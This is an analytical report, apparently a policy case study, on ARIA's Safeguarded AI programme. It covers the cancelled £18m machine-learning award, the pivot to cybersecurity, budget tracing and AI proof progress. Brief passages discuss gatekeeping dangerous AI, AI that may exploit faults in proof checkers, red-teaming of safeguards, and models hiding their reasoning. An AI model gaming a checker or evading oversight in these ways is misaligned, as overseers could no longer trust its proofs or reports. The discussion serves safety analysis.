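By late 2026, there was much more direct evidence about proofs. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) described OpenAI's release of 372 mathematical results on 6 October, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely a computer can approximate the best answer to many optimisation problems. He reported that this proof came with a certificate in Lean, as did some but not all of the other results. When he wrote, apparently almost none of the proofs had yet been understood by anyone. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards the conjecture for years, said that the paper was "impossible to read" without AI help.

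The following month, Levent Alpöge announced that Anthropic's models had proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a famous claim about the distribution of prime numbers. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) puts the Lean proof at 17.4 million lines.

AI has also become much faster at translating known mathematics into checkable form. In June, Boris Alexeev of OpenAI used the company's Sol model to formalise a counterexample to a conjecture of Paul Erdős. *human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, a mathematician's account of the work, reports that the model wrote 1.2 million lines of Lean in three weeks, some of it "horrible". At the rate implied by ARIA's figures for the verified compiler CompCert, that much proof would have taken about 70 person-years. This comparison favours the AI, because its proofs are probably far longer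 than necessary.

These results are strong evidence that a programme no longer needs to fund its own general-purpose proof finder. They are weaker evidence about verifying a power grid because people had already decided what to prove and no proof needed a model of the physical world, as with the software benchmarks.

Falling prices also affect the baseline. For the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) measured the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. That cost fell about 13-fold a year overall and 16-fold to 19-fold a year on mathematics. It fell fastest just after a model first reached a given score, and by two years later it was falling less than fivefold a year.

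If a team's proof tool costs a tenth as much per task as a general model, and the general model's price falls 16-fold a year, the tool's advantage would disappear in about ten months. The advantage would last longer if the tool ran on a general model, because the tool's costs would fall too. Roodman and Bye warn that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in practice, so a funder should record the actual bill whenever it reruns a baseline.

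Cheaper AI can also strengthen the case for continuing. If computing made up £6m of the remaining £18m and its price fell 13-fold, the project would need only about £12.5m, and the limit on q would rise from 61% to 73%.

### Components that lose or gain value

General AI progress affects the parts of a provable-safety programme very differently.

| Component | Likely effect of better general AI | Main reason |
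|---|---|---|
| Proof search | Mostly redundant | General models already find and formalise very hard proofs |
| Specialised model training | Mostly redundant | New general models overtake specially trained copies of old ones |
| Specifications | More valuable | Cheap proofs are useful only if they prove the right thing |
| Trusted checkers | More valuable | People will rely on proofs that nobody has read |
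| Human review | More valuable | AI produces far more work than experts can inspect |
| Validated world models | More valuable | Proofs about the physical world still need real measurements |
| Adoption | More valuable | Operators and regulators must still agree to use the result |

Dalrymple planned for the machine-learning organisation to take a copy of a frontier model and train it further in several ways at once, which looked sensible at the time. But if the time horizon of the best general models doubles every four months, it will double six times during a two-year award, and the team may have to repeat its training on each new model to keep up. Training a small, easily verified controller is a partial exception, because nobody would replace a fast, predictable grid controller with a large language model, although a general model could write the training code.

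Checkers become more important as proofs get longer. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the basic rules of logic. No person could check 17.4 million lines that way. A powerful AI that searches for any text the checker will accept is also more likely to stumble on a fault in the checker. Dalrymple told ARIA that a trusted checker gives AI models feedback that is much harder to game than ordinary software tests.

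A component can become more valuable and still be a poor use of the programme's money, because someone else may provide it. Lean already exists, so a new checker is worth funding only if it does something Lean does badly, such as checking risk calculations for large physical systems quickly. The funder should estimate q, the probability that someone else will provide the component, separately for each one. It is probably high for proof search and low for a grid operator's agreement to run a trial, because no improvement in mathematics will produce that agreement.

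Some evidence suggests that general AI is weaker at the work in the lower half of the table. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Writing a specification needs similar judgement, and earlier tests found that only 56% of one model's specifications passed an audit. AI companies can train models to write proofs by rewarding each proof that a checker accepts, but no equally simple test exists for whether a specification covers everything its users care about.

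### The case that AI will automate the rest too

This division of work may not last. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR concluded that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration and saw no bottleneck that would prevent more. If that is right, models could write and audit specifications better than most experts before a two-year project to improve specifications had finished.

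The evidence is hard for outsiders to assess because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. Even so, a funder would be unwise to assume that a weakness in November 2026 will last two years, since Cotra's forecast went out of date in less than two months.

Parts of the work would remain slow even with much more capable AI. An AI system can propose a limit on the risk of blackouts, but a regulator still has to accept it on behalf of the people who would lose power. Better AI could design more informative tests of a grid model and combine data from more places, but some evidence about rare failures will come only from running real equipment for a long time. Operators may also want to see a controller work through a winter before they rely on it.

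The counter-argument is therefore strongest for writing specifications, building world models and routine review, and weakest for collecting measurements and getting agreement. For the first three, the funder can keep awards short and run the same outside baseline it uses for proofs. It could, for instance, ask a general model to write specifications for the same systems and send both sets to auditors who don't know which is which. Measurements and agreements need an early start because a better model in 2027 could use a year of grid data but could not go back and collect it.

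## Redirecting or ending work: Safeguarded AI in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 ARIA cancelled a planned £18m award for machine-learning research that general AI models might soon make unnecessary, before it had chosen a team. Over the next eight months it also dropped the planned second phase of applications work, changed the programme's director and shifted its focus towards cybersecurity.

### Dating the decisions

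ARIA publicly explained the cancellation on 28 November 2025, in an interview with Dalrymple, but did not say when it had decided to cancel. Dalrymple told ARIA that departing from the selection process had not seemed possible "so close to applications closing". Applications were due by 1 October, so ARIA probably decided in September, about two months before the interview. It may have told the applicants before the interview.

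ARIA's later notices are undated, but the one about applications must date from 2026, because in it ARIA mentions an update from "late last year". Longterm Wiki, an automatically generated reference site, had recorded the notice by 25 March.

| When | What ARIA did | Evidence for the date |
|---|---|---|
| 25 June 2025 | Opened the £18m call | Dated call |
| Probably September 2025 | Stopped the selection | Applications were about to close |
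| 28 November 2025 | Explained the decision in public | Dated interview |
| January to March 2026 | Cancelled the second applications phase and chose cybersecurity | Longterm Wiki's record |
| February to May 2026 | Replaced Dalrymple with Ammann | Kathleen Fisher, who arrived in February, was already chief executive |
| May 2026 | Published the new thesis and the cybersecurity call | Dated documents |

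According to Dalrymple, four people took part in the first decision: Dalrymple, Ammann (then the programme's technical specialist), Ant Rowstron (ARIA's chief technology officer) and Ilan Gur (its chief executive). All four had changed jobs by July 2026, when ARIA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026) came out. Dalrymple was an adviser to the programme, Ammann directed it, Rowstron was chief AI scientist, and Gur had left and was advising from outside. A written record of their forecast about AI is therefore more useful, since none of them will still be in the post they held when they made it if it turns out to be wrong.

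### How ARIA stopped the machine-learning award

Dalrymple mentioned to Ammann and Rowstron that ARIA would more likely than not select nobody. Rowstron asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple had not considered this a real option but quickly agreed, and Gur approved it in a call. Rowstron had joined ARIA only in June, after Dalrymple had designed the award, which may have made it easier to suggest cancelling it.

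Under the original timetable, reviewers would have read the applications in October, Dalrymple would have interviewed a shortlist in November, and ARIA would have chosen a team, or decided to choose none, by December. That gate was designed to test whether any team was good enough. By September, Dalrymple doubted that even a good team would be worth £18m, and interviews could do little to resolve that doubt.

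The written applications might have helped, though, because Dalrymple had asked for baselines and forecasts of general AI progress. ARIA cancelled just before it would have received several separate answers to the question its decision depended on. The applicants wanted the money, so their answers would have been biased, and Dalrymple may already have heard much of what they would have said from the Phase 1 teams. But ARIA could have cancelled the award and still paid teams a small fee for their baselines.

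Stopping was also not obviously better than waiting. "More likely than not" leaves up to a 50% chance that ARIA would have made an award. For example, with a 30% chance of an award and another £300,000 in costs to ARIA and the applicants, waiting would have been worthwhile if the winning bid was likely to beat the best other use of the £18m by more than £1m. So the decision makes sense only if ARIA thought that even the best bid would have had little advantage over spending the money on tooling. Dalrymple said that a dedicated team now seemed much less valuable, which is consistent with this, but gave no figure.

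The cancellation freed the £18m two or three months early, when the programme had about 27 months left. ARIA was much slower to start the replacement work on applications. The first cybersecurity teams were due to begin on 1 September 2026, nearly a year after the cancellation.

#### The cost to applicants

By September, most applicants had probably done most of the work on a 30- to 50-page proposal. The funders who had conditionally committed £3.6m to each bid kept their money, but an applicant who had spent months persuading them might find it harder to go back to them with another idea. Researchers who had signed letters agreeing to join a new organisation may have turned down other jobs.

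ARIA had budgeted about £200,000 per team for Phase 1 proposals. ARIA's *Procurement Pipeline* (2025) also records two three-month Safeguarded AI awards in July 2025, £106,750 to Recursive Safeguarding and £99,975 to the Manufacturing Technology Centre, which may have funded such proposals. Teams outside Phase 1 had to pay for their own bids. If there were ten such teams, giving each £50,000 would have cost ARIA £500,000, under 3% of the cancelled award. This might have been worthwhile, because ARIA needed some of the same specialists to apply for its cybersecurity call a few months later.

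Cancelling before the call opened would have saved everyone time and money. Dalrymple cited models beating expectations throughout the previous 12 months, at least seven of which had passed by 25 June. If ARIA had run an outside baseline in the spring, it might have reached the same decision before anyone started writing a full bid.

#### Speed and transparency

The interview is unusually candid for a public funder. Dalrymple admits overlooking the option of stopping and credits a colleague with suggesting it. But the interview gives no estimate of the award's value, no baseline for the four objectives and no applicant's view, and it describes a discussion held entirely within ARIA. An applicant could reasonably ask why a trend already visible in June became decisive in September.

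A planned gate would have given applicants a rule to prepare for and outsiders a rule to check the decision against. It would probably also have been slower, and ARIA might have followed it even after its test was no longer the right one. ARIA could have kept most of the speed by adding one sentence to the call, such as "We will rerun the outside baseline on 1 September and cancel if general tools have closed half the gap to our two-year targets."

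ARIA's summary in its annual report to Parliament is less open than the interview. It describes the change as pivoting elements of the programme to strengthen its foundations and tooling, and does not mention that ARIA had cancelled its largest planned award.

### The reasons ARIA gave

ARIA has given four reasons for the changes, and they support different decisions. Only the first two appear in the November interview.

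Dalrymple's argument started from the claim that frontier models had advanced faster than expected. This is the best supported of the four claims, because it concerns what had already happened and METR's measurements agreed with it. It doesn't by itself justify cancelling, because better models could also have allowed the machine-learning team to do more with its £18m.

The decision depended more on a forecast that many of the capabilities the programme needed would soon arrive "by default", without ARIA paying for them. The forecast has turned out to be right for finding proofs, but there is much less evidence that it holds for world models and certified controllers. General AI progress also would not have produced the secure non-profit organisation that the award was meant to create.

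ARIA might therefore have cancelled too much. In the earlier illustrative project, which costs £18m and has a 31% chance of producing a £150m benefit, the funder should stop if general AI has more than a 61% chance of delivering the same result. Now suppose the project has two equally valuable halves. General AI has a 90% chance of replacing the half about reasoning and proofs, and a 40% chance of replacing the half about world models and controllers. The average is 65%, so the funder should cancel the whole award. But funding only the second half for £9m would still be worthwhile:

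$$(1-0.4)\times 0.31\times £75\text{m} \approx £14\text{m}$$

This assumes that one half is useful without the other, but Dalrymple had told applicants not to treat the objectives as separate. By 2026, though, a team could have used general AI tools for the missing half. ARIA has not explained why it did not offer a smaller award of this kind.

#### Open access to dangerous AI

In early 2026 ARIA gave a different reason for dropping the second applications phase. It said AI progress had falsified the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI (useful for both legitimate work and attacks) might not become openly available.

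Dalrymple's original plan was to contain the most capable AI in a secure facility and release only narrower products with guarantees. The application projects were meant to show that customers could get valuable results this way, with much less risk than general access to a chatbot would pose. The plan would protect the public only if dangerous models were hard to get elsewhere. If an attacker can download or rent one, a gatekeeper around somebody else's AI does not stop the attack, and it becomes more useful to make important software harder to break into.

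That argument is reasonable, but it applies only to gatekeepers as a way of restraining dangerous AI. A grid operator might still want a controller with a guarantee, regardless of which models attackers can download. ARIA also did not name the models it had in mind, or say whether "openly available" meant free to download or on sale. Because ARIA had set no test for the hypothesis in advance, outsiders can't check whether the result counts as a failure.

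#### International agreement

The fourth reason, which Ammann added in May 2026, was that timely international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme would therefore focus on making society more resilient. It had been more hopeful in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024), which suggested joint working groups, coordinated funding and information-sharing with other countries.

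Ammann may well be right, but gives no evidence for this judgement. The thesis refers readers to the November interview for more on the changes, but Dalrymple does not discuss international agreement there. Successful demonstrations were also originally meant to help create the consensus. ARIA gave up on that before any demonstration existed, so it was predicting that they would come too late or persuade too few governments.

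This was arguably a bigger change than the cancelled award. If governments and companies do not put all powerful AI behind gatekeepers, certified products can still be valuable, but they do much less to reduce the danger from AI that has no gatekeeper.

#### The choice of cybersecurity

Each of the four reasons could also support work outside cybersecurity. As a further reason, Dalrymple said in the interview that AI might change society sooner than expected, and that software teams find out quickly whether something works. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for the connections, now made over the public internet, between power stations, water systems and other infrastructure.

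Fisher, who had created the HACMS programme at DARPA, became chief executive three months later. Fisher's arrival may have strengthened the case for cybersecurity, but Dalrymple was already considering it.

### Where the £18m went

Ammann says that ARIA moved the £18m to tooling, to widen its scope and speed it up. It is hard to fit this into the programme's published budget. ARIA now says it is backing the eight cybersecurity projects with £22m, or £2.75m each on average. That is in the range it had planned for building teams, and £2m more than it first offered for the whole call. Adding this to the other amounts gives:

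| Work | Amount offered or announced |
|---|---|
| Theory | £5.4m |
| Software and interfaces | £14.2m |
| Sociotechnical research | £3.4m |
| Applications, first phase | £5.4m |
| Machine learning, first phase | £1m |
| Money moved to tooling | £18m |
| Cybersecurity | £22m |
| Total | £69.4m |

ARIA still describes Safeguarded AI as a £59m programme. If that figure is current and ARIA spent the other amounts in full, only £7.6m of the £18m can have gone to tooling. More likely, ARIA awarded less than it offered in some early calls, part of the £18m paid for cybersecurity, or the budget has grown. ARIA could settle this by publishing a one-page table of planned and actual spending.

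ARIA's contract lists give only a partial answer. They include five contracts, worth £12.8m in total, that appear to cover software and interfaces. These are with Obsidian Systems, Ink & Switch, HASH, Topos Research UK and the Topos Institute. ARIA signed them between 14 July and 4 September 2025, so they probably predate the cancellation.

ARIA's *Procurement Pipeline* (2026), which covers January to March, shows two smaller changes. On 5 January ARIA added £597,300 and 12 months to a grant to Topos Research UK, more than doubling it to about £1.07m. The list doesn't name the programme that the grant belongs to, but Topos Research UK runs one of Safeguarded AI's theory projects. In February ARIA gave Timaeus Research £186,017 for six months of work on Safeguarded AI.

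Large increases could be missing from this list, because ARIA includes an amendment only if it exceeds 50% of the contract's original value. ARIA could have added nearly £6.4m to the five software contracts without any of the increases appearing. When Ammann became director, ARIA also said there were no changes to tooling teams' contracts, funding or objectives. That probably meant the change of director had not affected them, but it makes the £18m harder to trace.

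The extra money may also have weakened the 12-month review that ARIA had planned for each software project, because an agency that has just moved £18m into tooling has a stronger reason to find that its tooling teams are doing well. The reviews would have been due between July and September 2026, counting from when ARIA signed the contracts. Ammann had already described tooling as "fully funded" in May, though this may only have meant that ARIA planned no more calls. ARIA's programme page does not report the results of the reviews.

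### Cancelled and surviving projects

ARIA let all the first-phase application projects run to their scheduled end. This probably cost little, because ARIA published its notice between January and March 2026 and the projects' funding was due to run out in about March. The timing was poor for the teams, who had at most about three months to find other funding for work they had expected to develop into full products.

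ARIA said it was considering extensions for a small number of teams that had made exceptional progress, and would contact them directly. It did not define exceptional progress, so a team could have found customers, collected data and built good models, and still have lost its next phase because it worked on power grids, not because it failed a gate. ARIA should tell each team in writing which reason applied, since an investor who sees only that the funding ended may assume that the project failed.

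In one surviving pilot project, a team led by the software company HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains. It built a library and mathematical models of supply-chain processes, identified promising uses for AI with guarantees, and is now testing them with industrial partners. HASH was in a stronger position than teams with only a pilot contract because it also has a separate 30-month, £3m contract with the programme, which lets it keep staff who know both the tools and the customers.

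Some of the datasets and benchmarks that ARIA had paid the pilots to produce could still serve as test problems for the toolkit. Ammann's thesis keeps energy, supply chains and clinical trials as possible later applications, and leaves open whether ARIA should hold another applications call in 2027. But if ARIA opened that call in January and again took about four months to start the work, teams would have only seven or eight months before the programme ended. That would leave little time to collect data again, so the old datasets would be very important.

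It is unclear whether anyone else can use them. ARIA makes tooling work open source or permissively licensed by default, but allows application projects to keep some parts private. A useful handover would list each pilot's models and data, who may use them, and which problems the team failed to solve. The unsolved problems would be the easiest to lose, because a team that has moved on has little reason to write them down.

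Theory work continued on a larger scale. ARIA listed at least 11 theory projects as active and at least seven as closed on its page of funded projects in September 2026. A closed project may simply have finished, and ARIA lists none as cancelled.

### Maintenance of the toolkit

In the revised thesis, Ammann names no replacement for the cancelled organisation, which was meant to approve the software teams' requirements and later maintain their code. Ammann lists maintenance, documentation, standards and governance among the questions the programme is still trying to answer.

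For now, the companies writing the tools presumably maintain them too. Counting from the dates in ARIA's contract list, Obsidian's contract ends in October 2027, those of the two Topos organisations in December 2027, and HASH's in January 2028. ARIA lists Ink & Switch's contract at 42 months, which would take it to January 2029, more than a year after the programme closes. This could be deliberate support for users or a mistake in the list. In early 2026 ARIA was paying Ink & Switch about £132,000 a month, a rate that would spend the contract's full value in roughly two years.

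Neglecting a proof checker is more dangerous than neglecting most other software, because one fault can cast doubt on every proof it has accepted. AI agents may soon write most repairs cheaply, but someone will still have to decide which changes to the trusted part are safe. Attackers would have good reason to submit harmful ones.

Maintenance need not cost much. Four engineers at £150,000 a year each would cost £1.2m over two years, under 7% of the cancelled award. That would allow time to find a permanent home. The Topos Institute, a software company or a new non-profit could employ them. ARIA has recently paid for longer-lasting organisations in other fields. In March 2026 it gave Convergent Research grants of £15.4m and £7.7m to set up two independent research organisations, one for brain interfaces and one for ecosystem resilience.

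The decision also affects present work. A company deciding in 2027 whether to build a product on the toolkit will want to know who will fix it in 2029. If ARIA leaves the decision until the final months, some potential users will already have chosen Lean or another established system.

### Learning or a moved goalpost

A funder moves the goalposts when it replaces a target it may miss with one it can reach, then presents reaching the new target as success at the original aim. A funder that drops a target because the evidence has changed, and says clearly what it no longer tests, has learned something. Comparing the programme's claims before and after the change helps show which happened at ARIA.

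| Claim | Status in late 2026 | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| One language can describe many kinds of system, their specifications and their proofs | Still under test | ARIA widened it to cover more software, hardware and groups of AI agents |
| AI can help experts build the best models of complex systems | No dedicated team | ARIA expects general AI to provide this |
| Certified controllers can compete with ordinary ones | Postponed, with no date | Theory continues, but security software comes first |
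| Real organisations will use systems with guarantees | Still under test, in a different field | Security software replaced grids and supply chains as the main case |
| Access to dangerous AI might stay restricted | Dropped | ARIA says events falsified it |
| Countries will agree in time to put powerful AI behind gatekeepers | Dropped as the main aim | Ammann considers it less likely |
| AI can make it practical to verify important software | New | Eight projects will test it |
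| A few people can steer and audit proofs produced by fleets of AI agents | New | AI agents became the toolkit's main intended users |
| Verified systems will make society more resilient to AI-enabled attacks | New | This replaced international agreement as the main route to safety |

ARIA seems to have cancelled the machine-learning area because of what it had learned. The evidence came from outside the programme, ARIA acted before it had spent the £18m, and making the award would have attracted fewer questions than cancelling it. Readers can work out what happened because ARIA still marks the area as cancelled on its funding page and keeps the original thesis online, and Ammann explains in an appendix how the numbering of the areas changed.

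The change in the overall aim is harder to defend. In April 2025 ARIA still described the aim as a gatekeeper for other AI agents, with guarantees like those people expect of nuclear power and passenger aircraft. In November it said its conviction in the programme's vision was unchanged. Six months later Ammann introduced the thesis as an account of "the new programme vision". Matt Clifford, ARIA's chair, wrote in the annual report that ARIA's revisions to its AI programmes had stayed true to their original intent. His claim is fair if the intent was to make mathematical guarantees useful, but not if it was to get the world to put powerful AI behind gatekeepers.

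The new targets are easier in one respect, because HACMS had already shown that small verified systems could survive serious attacks, but ARIA wants to do this for widely used software, quickly, and against attackers who also have AI, which is harder. ARIA has set no minimum scores, and Ammann plans to keep revising the standard of ambition, so ARIA could describe almost any outcome as near the frontier.

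The claim about certified controllers is the most awkward case because it was one of the original programme's main bets, and the redirection has neither confirmed nor refuted it. Even if all eight cybersecurity projects succeed, they will not show whether a certified grid controller can match an ordinary one on cost and performance. ARIA should therefore list this claim as untested when it reports on the programme, and should not count verified software as evidence for it.

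Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* page keeps the original wording of each goal the company has completed or substantially changed. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic set a goal of developing an internal method for finding ways around its safeguards that would at least match the combined efforts of everyone in its public reward scheme. It gave a target date of 1 January 2027, said how it would judge the result, and expressed "moderate confidence" of success. It marked the goal complete in October and explained why. Keeping the original wording makes quiet changes easy to spot, but because Anthropic judges its own results, the page does not show that the goals were hard enough. ARIA could also keep the original wording of the claims in the table.

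### A similar change at Anthropic

Anthropic's interpretability team, which had aimed to explain neural networks fully by breaking them into understandable parts, has also moved to more immediate work. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that over the previous year the team had shifted towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete explanation had proved difficult, while translating a model's internal activity into text was working better. Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), and said it now chose problems partly by asking where it had an advantage over others.

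AI progress pushed the two organisations in the same direction for nearly opposite reasons. ARIA concluded that better models would reduce the need for its machine-learning team, while Lindsey argues that they increase the need for interpretability, partly because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Reading a model's written reasoning then reveals less, so researchers need tools that examine the model's internals. Anthropic also needs to explain incidents in which its models have misbehaved.

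Anthropic's team could change direction gradually by moving its researchers between problems and continuing some basic science. ARIA had arranged its machine-learning work as one large award to a new organisation, so it had no existing team to redirect when its expectations changed. Several smaller awards would have made it harder to arrange the security and governance that Dalrymple wanted, but they would have let ARIA end the work on proofs and keep a group working on models of the physical world.
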